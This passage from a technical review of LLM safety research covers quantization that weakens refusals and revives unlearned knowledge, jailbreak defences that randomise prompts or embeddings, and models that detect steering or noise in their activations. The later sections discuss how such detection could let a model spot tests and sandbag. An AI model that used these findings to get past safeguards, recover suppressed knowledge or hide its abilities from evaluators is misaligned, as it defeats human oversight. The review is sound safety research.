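which is 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama. The part that stays the same is [s(1) + s(−1)] / 2, or 1.6 and −3.3 points. Most of each shift therefore reverses when the error does. It also grows almost in proportion to the error, while the random errors average close to zero. All this is what one would expect if the rounding error happened to point partly along a direction in weight space that makes the model more or less willing to comply.

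The evidence that the exact arrangement of the errors matters is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled errors lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real shift, so some of its change may come from the sizes of the errors in each group. Neither mirror image shifted behaviour significantly, though each differed clearly from the real copy. Six random draws per model give only a rough estimate of how far a random error can shift behaviour.

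Ordinary quality checks can therefore miss the problem. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant while raising its perplexity on harmless replies by only about 0.5 percent. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B in a different 4-bit format, MXFP4, lost more of its ability to predict text than any other sound copy, but its harmful output barely changed. In 10.5 percent of replies to harmless prompts, this copy also failed to stop and went on to invent the user's next message.

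The number of bits did not predict the shifts any better. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, a widely used format for running models on personal computers, shifted neither model. Kaya advises using 8 bits if memory allows and otherwise testing each 4-bit copy against its original.

### Why wider audits disagree

Audits of different copies give different results, as expected if the effect depends on the particular error. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, a standard measure of text quality fell by no more than 2 points or rose, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies. The largest change in refusal, as labelled by another language model, was 57 points.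 A more direct count of refusals showed a drop of 68 points for one copy of Llama-3.2-1B. No Q4_K_M copy changed by more than 3 points, which agrees with Kaya's results for that format.

Some of the large drops are a little suspicious, because the two worst copies of Llama-3.2-1B also improved in text quality by more than 8 points. Rounding wouldn't obviously improve a model, so something else, such as the software or prompt format, may have differed too. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are also hard to reconcile with Kaya's. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ reduced the model's refusals by more than 20 points, but in Kaya's jailbreak test, AWQ made almost no difference and GPTQ made the model less compliant. The prompts were different, and the copies may have been too, since the same method can produce different weights when applied with different sample text.

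Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, built a set of 1,067 difficult prompts and used a language model to judge the replies. The judge's verdicts matched human ones 92 percent of the time. An early version of the study covered 24 settings and found that the safety ranking of the methods reversed between two models. According to Kaya, the study now covers 66 low-precision variants and finds no method consistently safest.

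| Share of safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves some especially important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral.

The choice of baseline can exaggerate the harm from rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 42.4 percent for a copy of Llama-2-7B rounded with AWQ and, in a separate table, 0.3 percent for the original. But the AWQ test sampled outputs more randomly, and with that sampling the original's rate was already 29.8 percent, so rounding added about 13 points rather than 42. Other methods in the study fine-tune the model while rounding it, and with these the training text mattered more than the number of bits. With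 one of them, attack success was 18.5 percent after training on ten harmless examples and 77.4 percent after training on ten harmful ones.

The average change across many models is much smaller than the extreme cases. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports that, at 4 bits, refusal fell by an average of 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by an average of 2.6. All of its measuring instruments showed changes in the same direction, but the sizes differed. An average like this is compatible with Kaya's opposite shifts, and a developer can infer little from it about any one copy. Good performance on other tasks is also a poor guide. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions best of the models tested at 4 bits, yet its refusal rate fell the most, by 17.8 percent.

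Some researchers try to build safety into the rounding itself. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, adjust the weights before rounding to minimise

L = KL(chat model, rounded model) − α · KL(pretrained model, rounded model).

The first KL divergence keeps the rounded model close to the safety-trained chat model on its most likely tokens. The second pushes it away from the earlier model, which had no safety training, on the tokens where those two models differ most. Both the weights and the activations were rounded to 4 bits, which degrades a model more than rounding the weights alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 percent on a safety test before rounding, 57.5 percent after rounding with the best existing method, and 60.1 percent with the new method.

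SafetyBench tests models with multiple-choice questions about safety. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and to a version with its refusal direction removed, and both scored 73.9 percent. When the researchers used their own prompts instead, human judges rated 91 percent of the ordinary model's replies safe, compared with 59 percent for the modified version. A gain on SafetyBench is therefore poor evidence that a low-precision model still refuses harmful requests.

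### Looking for recognition before the reply

Instead of judging replies, a tester can check whether a rounded model still represents a request as dangerous. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, proposed a protocol for this in July 2026. It reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply begins. At each layer, a tool called the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, and turns the result into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use. The protocol takes the top 100 and counts those on a fixed list of words related to refusal, risk and illegality. Adding the counts across layers gives a total T for the prompt, and the main score is

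SafetyAUC = P(T for a dangerous prompt > T for a harmless one),

where each prompt is a random draw from its set. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The dangerous set has 313 prompts, and the 320 harmless ones contain alarming words, so a model can't score well just by reacting to vocabulary. A second score does the same for words that signal willingness to comply. The protocol needs no judge and only one pass through the model for each prompt.

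The table shows how six models changed from 16 to 4 bits. The last column comes from an ordinary test of the replies.

| Model | Danger recognition | Compliance signal | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
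| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 0.503 → 0.506 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.838 → 0.850 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

Danger recognition changed very little at 8 bits, and at 4 bits it fell noticeably only in the smallest model. The compliance signal on dangerous prompts rose in all three ordinary Qwen models. But none of the three gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, and all three refused slightly more often, so the behavioural results don't support Prosvirnin and colleagues' claim that this rise is the main weakness of rounded models. The rise might matter under stronger attacks than the plain requests in this test, or the word counts might only reflect a change in how the models phrase a refusal.

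Other internal measures can also fail to show whether a copy's behaviour has changed. Kaya found that rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from refusal, consistent with its behaviour, but several copies with unchanged behaviour had moved nearly as far. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal direction in every rounded copy tested had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. Changes in the first words of refusals were more informative. A score based on them flagged all ten copies that Kadadekar considered dangerous or nearly so, and cleared 23 of 45 copies. However, Kadadekar set the score's thresholds on those same copies, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

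Unlike the other models, the model with refusal removed partly regained its recognition of danger after rounding. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that removing refusal depends on a precise edit to the weights and that rounding makes the edit less exact. The effect on behaviour was slight, but the same kind of reversal is much larger when a developer rounds a model after unlearning.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

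Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models that had unlearned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and NPO, with an added term to protect general ability. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits restored very little.

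Later papers, including the one by Wee and colleagues, quote this average as a maximum, "up to 83 percent". The average also seems to be relative to a rounded copy of the original model, which has itself lost some of its memory. Measured against the unrounded original, the scores for memorised text and factual knowledge in the earlier paper's main table average about 62 percent. That is still a large recovery for a step that needs no training and no access to the forgotten text.

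Suppose unlearning moves the third weight in the worked example from 0.03 to 0.04. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.05, so the edit disappears. It survives at 8 bits, where the levels are only 0.003 apart. Developers keep unlearning edits small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, which makes the edits especially easy for rounding to remove. The scores on the news articles fit this explanation well. A rounded copy of the original model scored 54.4 for factual knowledge, and rounded copies of four unlearned models scored between 50.1 and 53.7.

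Rounding doesn't remove every small edit, though. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding levels 0.05 apart, changing each weight by 0.01 moves one in five across a rounding boundary, and those weights change by the full 0.05. The edit is therefore preserved on average, but it is apparently too noisy to keep the knowledge suppressed. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring the share of edited weights that still differ from the originals after rounding, which would let a developer estimate the risk before releasing a copy.

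To prevent this recovery, Zhang and colleagues make larger edits to fewer parts of the model. With one method, this cut the score for reciting the novels after rounding from 66.0 to zero. With another, it prevented most of the recovery but reduced the model's scores for truthfulness and factual recall almost to zero even before rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead trains the model so that the knowledge stays suppressed when its weights change slightly, much as the zeroth-order method trained models to keep refusing under noise.

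Later tests have reproduced the recovery, but only for some kinds of unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that one of SimNPO's memorisation scores rose from zero to 71 after rounding to 4 bits, while all four of RMU's scores fell. Other methods that, like RMU, work on a model's activations also showed little or no consistent recovery in *KUDA* (2026) and *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025). *DurableUn* (2026) found strong recovery at 4 bits when the unlearning was in a separate low-rank adapter, but different behaviour once the adapter was merged into the main weights.

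Rounding is therefore a test for hidden knowledge that takes little compute. If the knowledge returns, the model had evidently kept it. A negative result is inconclusive, because the developer may have deleted the knowledge or may have used a method such as RMU, whose scrambled activations survive rounding and can still conceal what the model knows.

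## Random changes to the prompt as a defence

This defence makes small random changes to every prompt, in the hope that attacks stop working while ordinary requests still get good answers. Unlike rounding, unlearning and steering, it does not require access to the model's weights or activations, so a company can use it to protect a model it reaches only through someone else's interface.

### A vote among altered copies

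*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this defence. It targets jailbreaks that add a string of nonsense characters to a harmful request. An automated search finds the string, typically using about 256,000 queries to a model.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and changes q percent of the characters in each. It can swap scattered characters for random ones, insert extra ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a successful jailbreak or not. The judge may be another model or a search for stock refusal phrases. The user receives one answer picked at random from those with the majority label.

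The nonsense strings break easily because they depend on an exact sequence of tokens, and changing one character can split the text into different tokens. Ordinary sentences mostly stay understandable because a misspelt word can be inferred from the words around it. When Robey and colleagues swapped 10 percent of the characters in the strings, attack success fell from 98 percent in Vicuna and 51 percent in Llama 2 to below 1 percent in both.

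Random changes to the prompt work less well against jailbreaks written as fluent text, because these jailbreaks work through their meaning. In the PAIR attack, one language model rewrites a request until another model complies. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 82 to 47 percent on Vicuna and from 50 to 25 percent on GPT-4.

Filtering prompts by perplexity is a much simpler defence that also stops the nonsense strings. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, found that such a filter caught all of them while rejecting under 1 percent of harmless prompts. The filter did badly against fluent attacks, so those are the main reason to accept SmoothLLM's greater drawbacks.

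### From one copy to many

Let p be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. The copies are independent, so the chance that exactly t of them do so is C(N, t)·p^t·(1 − p)^(N − t), where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

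With three copies and p = 0.7, this is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78 percent. With p = 0.4 it is 35 percent. With ten copies the figures are 95 and 37 percent, and with a hundred they are over 99.9 percent and 3 percent. Using many copies therefore helps only if a single copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack.

To calculate p, Robey and colleagues assume that the string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. If the prompt has m characters, s of them in the string, and SmoothLLM swaps M characters in total, then

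p = Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and s.

This leaves out a small correction for random characters that happen to match the ones they replace. The original paper has C(M, i) instead of C(s, i), apparently by mistake. The average attack on Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the string, which gives the following results.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One copy, q = 5% | Ten copies, q = 5% | One copy, q = 10% | Ten copies, q = 10% |
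|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 53% | 69% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1% | about 0% | 81% | 99.5% |

The guarantee is thus very sensitive to k, which the defender doesn't know.

### A guarantee with exceptions

Real attacks have no sharp threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters and found that attack success decays gradually and levels off above zero. For nonsense strings against Llama 2, with i characters swapped, they fitted

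attack success = 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

They replace the k-unstable assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. This multiplies the formula for p by 1 − ε and turns it into a lower bound. In their worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05, for which the fitted curve gives k = 6, and wants the defence to succeed 95 percent of the time. They recommend ten copies, but their formula gives a p of about 0.93, so two would be enough.

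A larger problem with that calculation is that the fitted curve averages over many attacks. A 5 percent average could mean that every attack survives in 5 percent of copies, or that 5 percent of attacks survive in every copy. Voting almost eliminates the risk in the first case but doesn't reduce it in the second. The new guarantee also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defence, and defenders have to refit the curve for each model, attack and type of change. The curve for PAIR, for example, decays more slowly and levels off higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

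Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, avoid k altogether. They prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

p ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 95 percent success rate, this bound requires p to be at least 0.89, but the exact sum requires only about 0.7, so the bound is not as tight as they claim. The bound also doesn't show whether p is that high for any particular attack.

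Guarantees for image classifiers don't need this kind of assumption about each attack, because they rely on adding Gaussian noise to pixel values. Text has no values halfway between two letters, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead bases its guarantee on randomly removing parts of the prompt.

### What harmless requests lose

Robey and colleagues measured accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and OpenBookQA (school science), using 20 copies of each prompt with swapped characters.

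| Characters changed | PIQA, Llama 2 | PIQA, Vicuna | OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | OpenBookQA, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 77.4% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| 2% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| 5% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.8% | 23.2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The paper describes the OpenBookQA scores with and without the defence as particularly close, but changing 5 percent of the characters lowered both models' scores to about chance. Overwriting a continuous patch of characters did less harm to accuracy on PIQA, where Llama 2 still scored 70.3 percent.

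Written answers probably suffer more. Llama 2's PIQA score at 5 percent rose from 55 percent with two copies to 64 percent with twenty, which suggests that the vote was on the answer itself. In ordinary use, the vote only decides whether to comply or refuse, and the user gets a reply to one damaged copy. Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut accuracy on a test of following exact instructions from 38 to 20 percent for Vicuna, from 62 to 31 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63 to 44 percent for GPT-3.5.

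None of these studies measured the damage to code, numbers or names separately, although a single wrong character often matters in them. At 5 percent, SmoothLLM changes ten characters in a 200-character piece of code. An eight-digit account number has about a 34 percent chance of having at least one digit replaced, and the original digit can't be recovered from context. Robey and colleagues drew replacements from 100 printable characters, only ten of which are digits, so the result would usually be a visible error rather than a plausible wrong number.

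The defence also makes models refuse more harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a version with four copies and 10 percent swaps on Vicuna-7B. Refusals rose from 8 to 20 percent on 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones, and from 16 to 31 percent on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. The success rate of an automated attack that writes fluent prompts fell only from 74 to 65 percent. A separate classifier that screens prompts and replies reduced the attack's success rate to 3 percent, but refusal rates on the same harmless sets were 26 and 35 percent.

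Combining safeguards made over-refusal much worse. Seven together, including SmoothLLM and the classifier, refused 83 of the 100 matched prompts. The 83 include 23 that none of the seven refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these 23 refusals to interactions between the safeguards, since the altered copies and a system prompt that encourages refusal both change how the model replies.

Running N copies takes N times the computation, but the delay can grow much less if the hardware processes the copies together. On Vicuna, ten copies took 4.2 seconds per prompt and two took 3.7. Two copies were enough to reduce the success rate of nonsense strings from 98 to 14 percent at q = 10. The judge can add more computation. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM worked better with the classifier Llama Guard than with a phrase search,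 but needed the extra model and about ten forward passes. Robey and colleagues point out that finding a nonsense string takes far more queries than defending against it. But the defender has to run the extra copies on every request, most of which are harmless, while an attacker only has to find each string once.

An obvious remedy is to use the copies only for the vote and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried this, counting only a unanimous vote as compliance, and fully restored accuracy on instructions. As printed, their rule answers the original prompt when the copies don't comply, which would release the jailbroken answer, so they presumably applied the reverse. A single refusing copy could then block a harmless request. A test of innocuous writing instructions would barely detect this problem, because a model has little reason to refuse them.

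### Rewording and repairing the prompt

Random characters put the prompt itself off distribution. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the copies of the prompt closer to normal text with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing, summarising or translating. The method can choose among these changes at random or with a small trained network. The disrupt-and-rectify method of Lin and colleagues first damages some characters or words, then applies one of these changes to turn the copy back into ordinary prose.

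In one example, the user asked for a letter to a friend in all lowercase. After the disruption step altered a few words of the prompt, Vicuna wrote the letter with normal capitals. With the repaired prompt, it used only lowercase.

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on Vicuna. The first three columns of results are attack success rates. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

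| Defence | Nonsense strings | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 37.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing, random choice | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 25.2% |
| Semantic smoothing, trained choice | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, random choice | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5% |
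| Disrupt-and-rectify, trained choice | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The methods that reword the prompt keep it closer to normal text than SmoothLLM does. Here they did less damage and, with one exception, blocked more attacks. A likely reason they blocked more is that a paraphrase can drop the nonsense string or rewrite the story that disguises a harmful request, while SmoothLLM's scattered typing errors leave the story intact.

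Most of the improvement came from the trained network. It reduced PAIR's success under semantic smoothing from 42 to 22 percent, and adding the disruption step reduced it only to 20 percent. Since all the published PAIR rates are even numbers, the test probably used about 50 requests, so the final two-point drop may reflect a single request. The training rewarded the network for blocking jailbreaks, and the network may do worse on attacks unlike those it trained on.

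Some of disrupt-and-rectify's 17-point advantage over SmoothLLM in instruction-following may also come from which version of the question each method answers, rather than from the repair. After a vote to comply, disrupt-and-rectify answers the original question, while SmoothLLM answers a damaged copy.

When Lin and colleagues let the PAIR attack adapt to each defence, it succeeded 60 percent of the time against SmoothLLM and 22 percent against disrupt-and-rectify with the trained network. Disrupt-and-rectify took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for an undefended model.

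### Noise in the word embeddings

Hase and colleagues leave the text unchanged and add random noise to its embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token. This moves the intervention from the input to the activations, because a noisy embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token a user could type.

The RESTA method makes ten noisy copies of the embeddings of the user's text. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each copy, and the most common prediction is added to all of them. After 20 tokens, the model continues the reply from the original prompt, without noise. This limits the extra computation to the start of the reply, which mostly determines whether the model refuses.

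Some of the noise only stretches or shrinks each embedding along its own direction, in the hope of preserving its meaning. The table shows results for Vicuna-13B with this kind of noise, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers.

| Defence | Nonsense strings | PAIR | Win rate | Instructions followed |
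|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not given | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | not given | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

Within this method, milder noise protects less. At σ = 0.4, the model kept nearly all of its usefulness, but half of the PAIR attacks still succeeded. Raising σ to 1.0 lowered the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points, but also lowered instruction-following by 17 points. Every setting in the table preserved more usefulness than SmoothLLM.

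The voting scheme does not explain all of this. When Hase and colleagues used the same token-by-token vote but altered characters instead of adding noise to the embeddings, 44 percent of attacks using nonsense strings and 63 percent of PAIR attacks succeeded.

Noise in every direction worked at σ between 0.01 and 0.04. Each embedding in this model has 5,120 numbers, so this noise has a typical length of about 0.7 to 2.9. That is at least as large as the noise along a single direction, even though σ is much smaller.

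These results seem to conflict with the finding that activation noise weakens refusals, possibly because the two kinds of experiment start from different prompts. Hase and colleagues tested jailbreaks, most of which already worked on the undefended Vicuna, so noise could lower the success rate much more than it could raise it. They did not report what the noise does to plain harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

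### Harmful requests that lose their warning signs

Random changes to a prompt could also create new failures. If they alter the word that would have triggered a refusal, the model might answer a harmful request it would otherwise decline. There is little evidence for this, and none of these studies isolated the effect of losing such a word.

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It found that random changes to harmful prompts raised success rates in safety-trained models by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points over 25 attempts per prompt. This doesn't show that SmoothLLM has the same effect, because SmoothLLM uses a majority vote and the paper's measure didn't require most of the altered prompts to succeed. If a model complied by accident with one altered copy in twenty, the chance that it would comply with at least six of ten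 is about three in a million, but the vote doesn't protect against a change that makes most copies look harmless.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are mildly reassuring. Undefended Vicuna fulfilled 7 percent of plain harmful requests, and the version defended with altered copies of the prompt fulfilled 3 percent. Under the fluent attack, 43 of 300 attempts succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. The attack searched for new prompts against the defended model, so those 15 successes don't show that altering characters caused compliance. In Llama 2, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it, but a comparison on identical prompts indicated that most of the difference came from the prompts the attack had found.

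Heavy changes can also make the judge misclassify replies. With 20 percent of the characters swapped, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question made no sense, which the phrase search counted as a successful jailbreak. Robey and colleagues think this explains why attack success was sometimes higher at larger values of q when there were four or fewer copies. The mistake affects the defence as well as its evaluation, because SmoothLLM uses the same judge to decide the vote.

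## Models that notice they have been altered

Testers who steer a model or add noise to it usually assume that the model can't detect the change. If it can, the change may reveal the test even when nothing in the prompt looks suspicious. A model that behaves well under observation might then do so because it noticed the steering meant to stop it from recognising a test, and a sandbagging model might hide its ability more carefully once it notices the noise.

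### Finding the disturbed sentence

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models of 8 to 36 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. They disturbed the activations only while the model processed one target sentence, changing the output of the attention and MLP components in every layer. They either added Gaussian noise to this output or applied dropout. Dropout, which some developers use during training to make models more robust, set each entry of the output vector to zero with probability p and multiplied the rest by 1/(1 − p). An entry h then keeps its average value but varies around it with standard deviation

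|h| · √(p / (1 − p)).

In the first test, the prompt contained two copies of a sentence. The researchers disturbed one copy and asked the model which one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Every model reached about 80 percent or more at a high enough dose, and most reached 100 percent. The models could do this at doses at which they could still answer at least 95 percent of easy questions about the sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the usable range of dropout ran from p = 0.18, where its accuracy was still at chance, to p = 0.54. By the formula, each entry varied by 47 percent of its own size at p = 0.18 and by 108 percent at p = 0.54, so these were strong disturbances, though confined to one short sentence.

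Models find it harder to judge a sentence without an undisturbed copy to compare it with. When asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, no model wrongly answered "yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the highest levels of disturbance, most models correctly answered "yes" at least 66 percent of the time for dropout and 96 percent for noise, but Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did worse. Models rarely agreed that an English sentence was in French, so the disturbance did not simply make them answer "yes" to everything. They also did not assign the disturbed copy a lower probability. When it came second in a pair, most models assigned it a higher probability than an undisturbed copy.

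### Telling dropout from noise

Most of the models could not reliably identify which disturbance they had received. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved at identifying both dropout and noise as the dose rose. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering "dropout". From the lowest dose to the highest, its accuracy rose from 95.8 to 99.0 percent on dropout and from 4.4 to 14.5 percent on noise. Its average accuracy across the two rose from 50 to 57 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

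The labels "masking" and "jitter" give better evidence because the model had no strong preference between them. With these labels, it identified noise correctly 86.7 percent of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern, so the model seems to connect the disturbance with what the words mean. Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt.

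Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use dropout as a sign that it is in training and behave differently there. But dropout in training would affect every token, while their models always had undisturbed text for comparison. The noise test for sandbagging also affects every token, and it changes the weights instead of the activations. A model might recognise these disturbances too, but the experiments don't show that it can.

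### Concepts injected into Claude

A steering vector has a meaning, so a model might recognise both that someone has added one and what it means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. The vector for each concept was again a difference between activations.

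With a concept injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it wrote anything about the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text.

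Random vectors were much harder for the model to notice. It noticed none until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. This weakens the common control of comparing a meaningful vector with a random one of the same length. If only the meaningful vector changes behaviour, that may be because the model noticed only that one.

The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent of trials without one, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

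### A signal that the answer can hide

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) extended the result to an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only while it processed an earlier turn of the conversation, then switched the steering off before asking about it. The model could still draw on the steered turn because a transformer caches intermediate results for earlier tokens.

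An injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent when the model was asked a plain question, but from 0.8 to 39.9 percent when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The researchers also estimated what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent a few layers before the end, then fell sharply in the last two or three. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has not registered the injection.

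The document's effect did not carry over to Llama-3.3-70B, where the document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points, so some of the effect may come from the model becoming less certain in general.

Refusal training may be one reason for the denials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that models detected injections much better when their refusal directions were removed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that detection in Gemma3-27B rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. A steering vector that happens to weaken refusal could therefore also make a model more likely to report that something has changed.

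### Recognising steering or sensing something odd

Models often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. In a replication with two much larger open models, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found detection rates of up to 54 percent in Qwen3-235B and 32 percent in Llama 3.1 405B, counting only coherent replies. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" three quarters of the time. In one of the settings where detection worked best, the injected model also claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 percent of the time. It reported injections more often than that, but injection evidently also makes it more likely to accept strange claims about itself.

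Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether such reports are about the activations. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The added line was visible to the models, so they may simply have handled the three-way question badly. Still, the result is at least as consistent with a general sense that something is odd as with a specific sense of tampering.

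A general sense that something is odd could be enough to interfere with a test if it makes a model more cautious. But unusual prompts from ordinary users would also produce this sense, so it would be an unreliable sign of a test.

### Training a model to detect steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected vectors. The training used 500 concepts, and the test used 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of the injections and named the concept in 71.2 percent. No model gave a false alarm in the main evaluation. However, in a separate test of Gemma 2 9B that varied the vector's position in the prompt, the false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 percent.

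They explain why detection should be learnable with a standard result from statistics. Suppose that activations at the injection point normally vary around an average μ with covariance Σ. The best detector for a known vector v then calculates

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ),

where h′ is the activation it receives, and reports an injection when s is high. Steering at strength α raises the average of s by α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) of its own standard deviations. If the detector allows 1 percent false alarms, it catches about 9 percent of injections when that separation is 1, 37 percent when it is 2 and 95 percent when it is 4. Detection should therefore improve abruptly with dose, as it did in Gemma 2 9B, from zero at a strength of 0.5 to 56 percent at 1 and 94 percent at 2.

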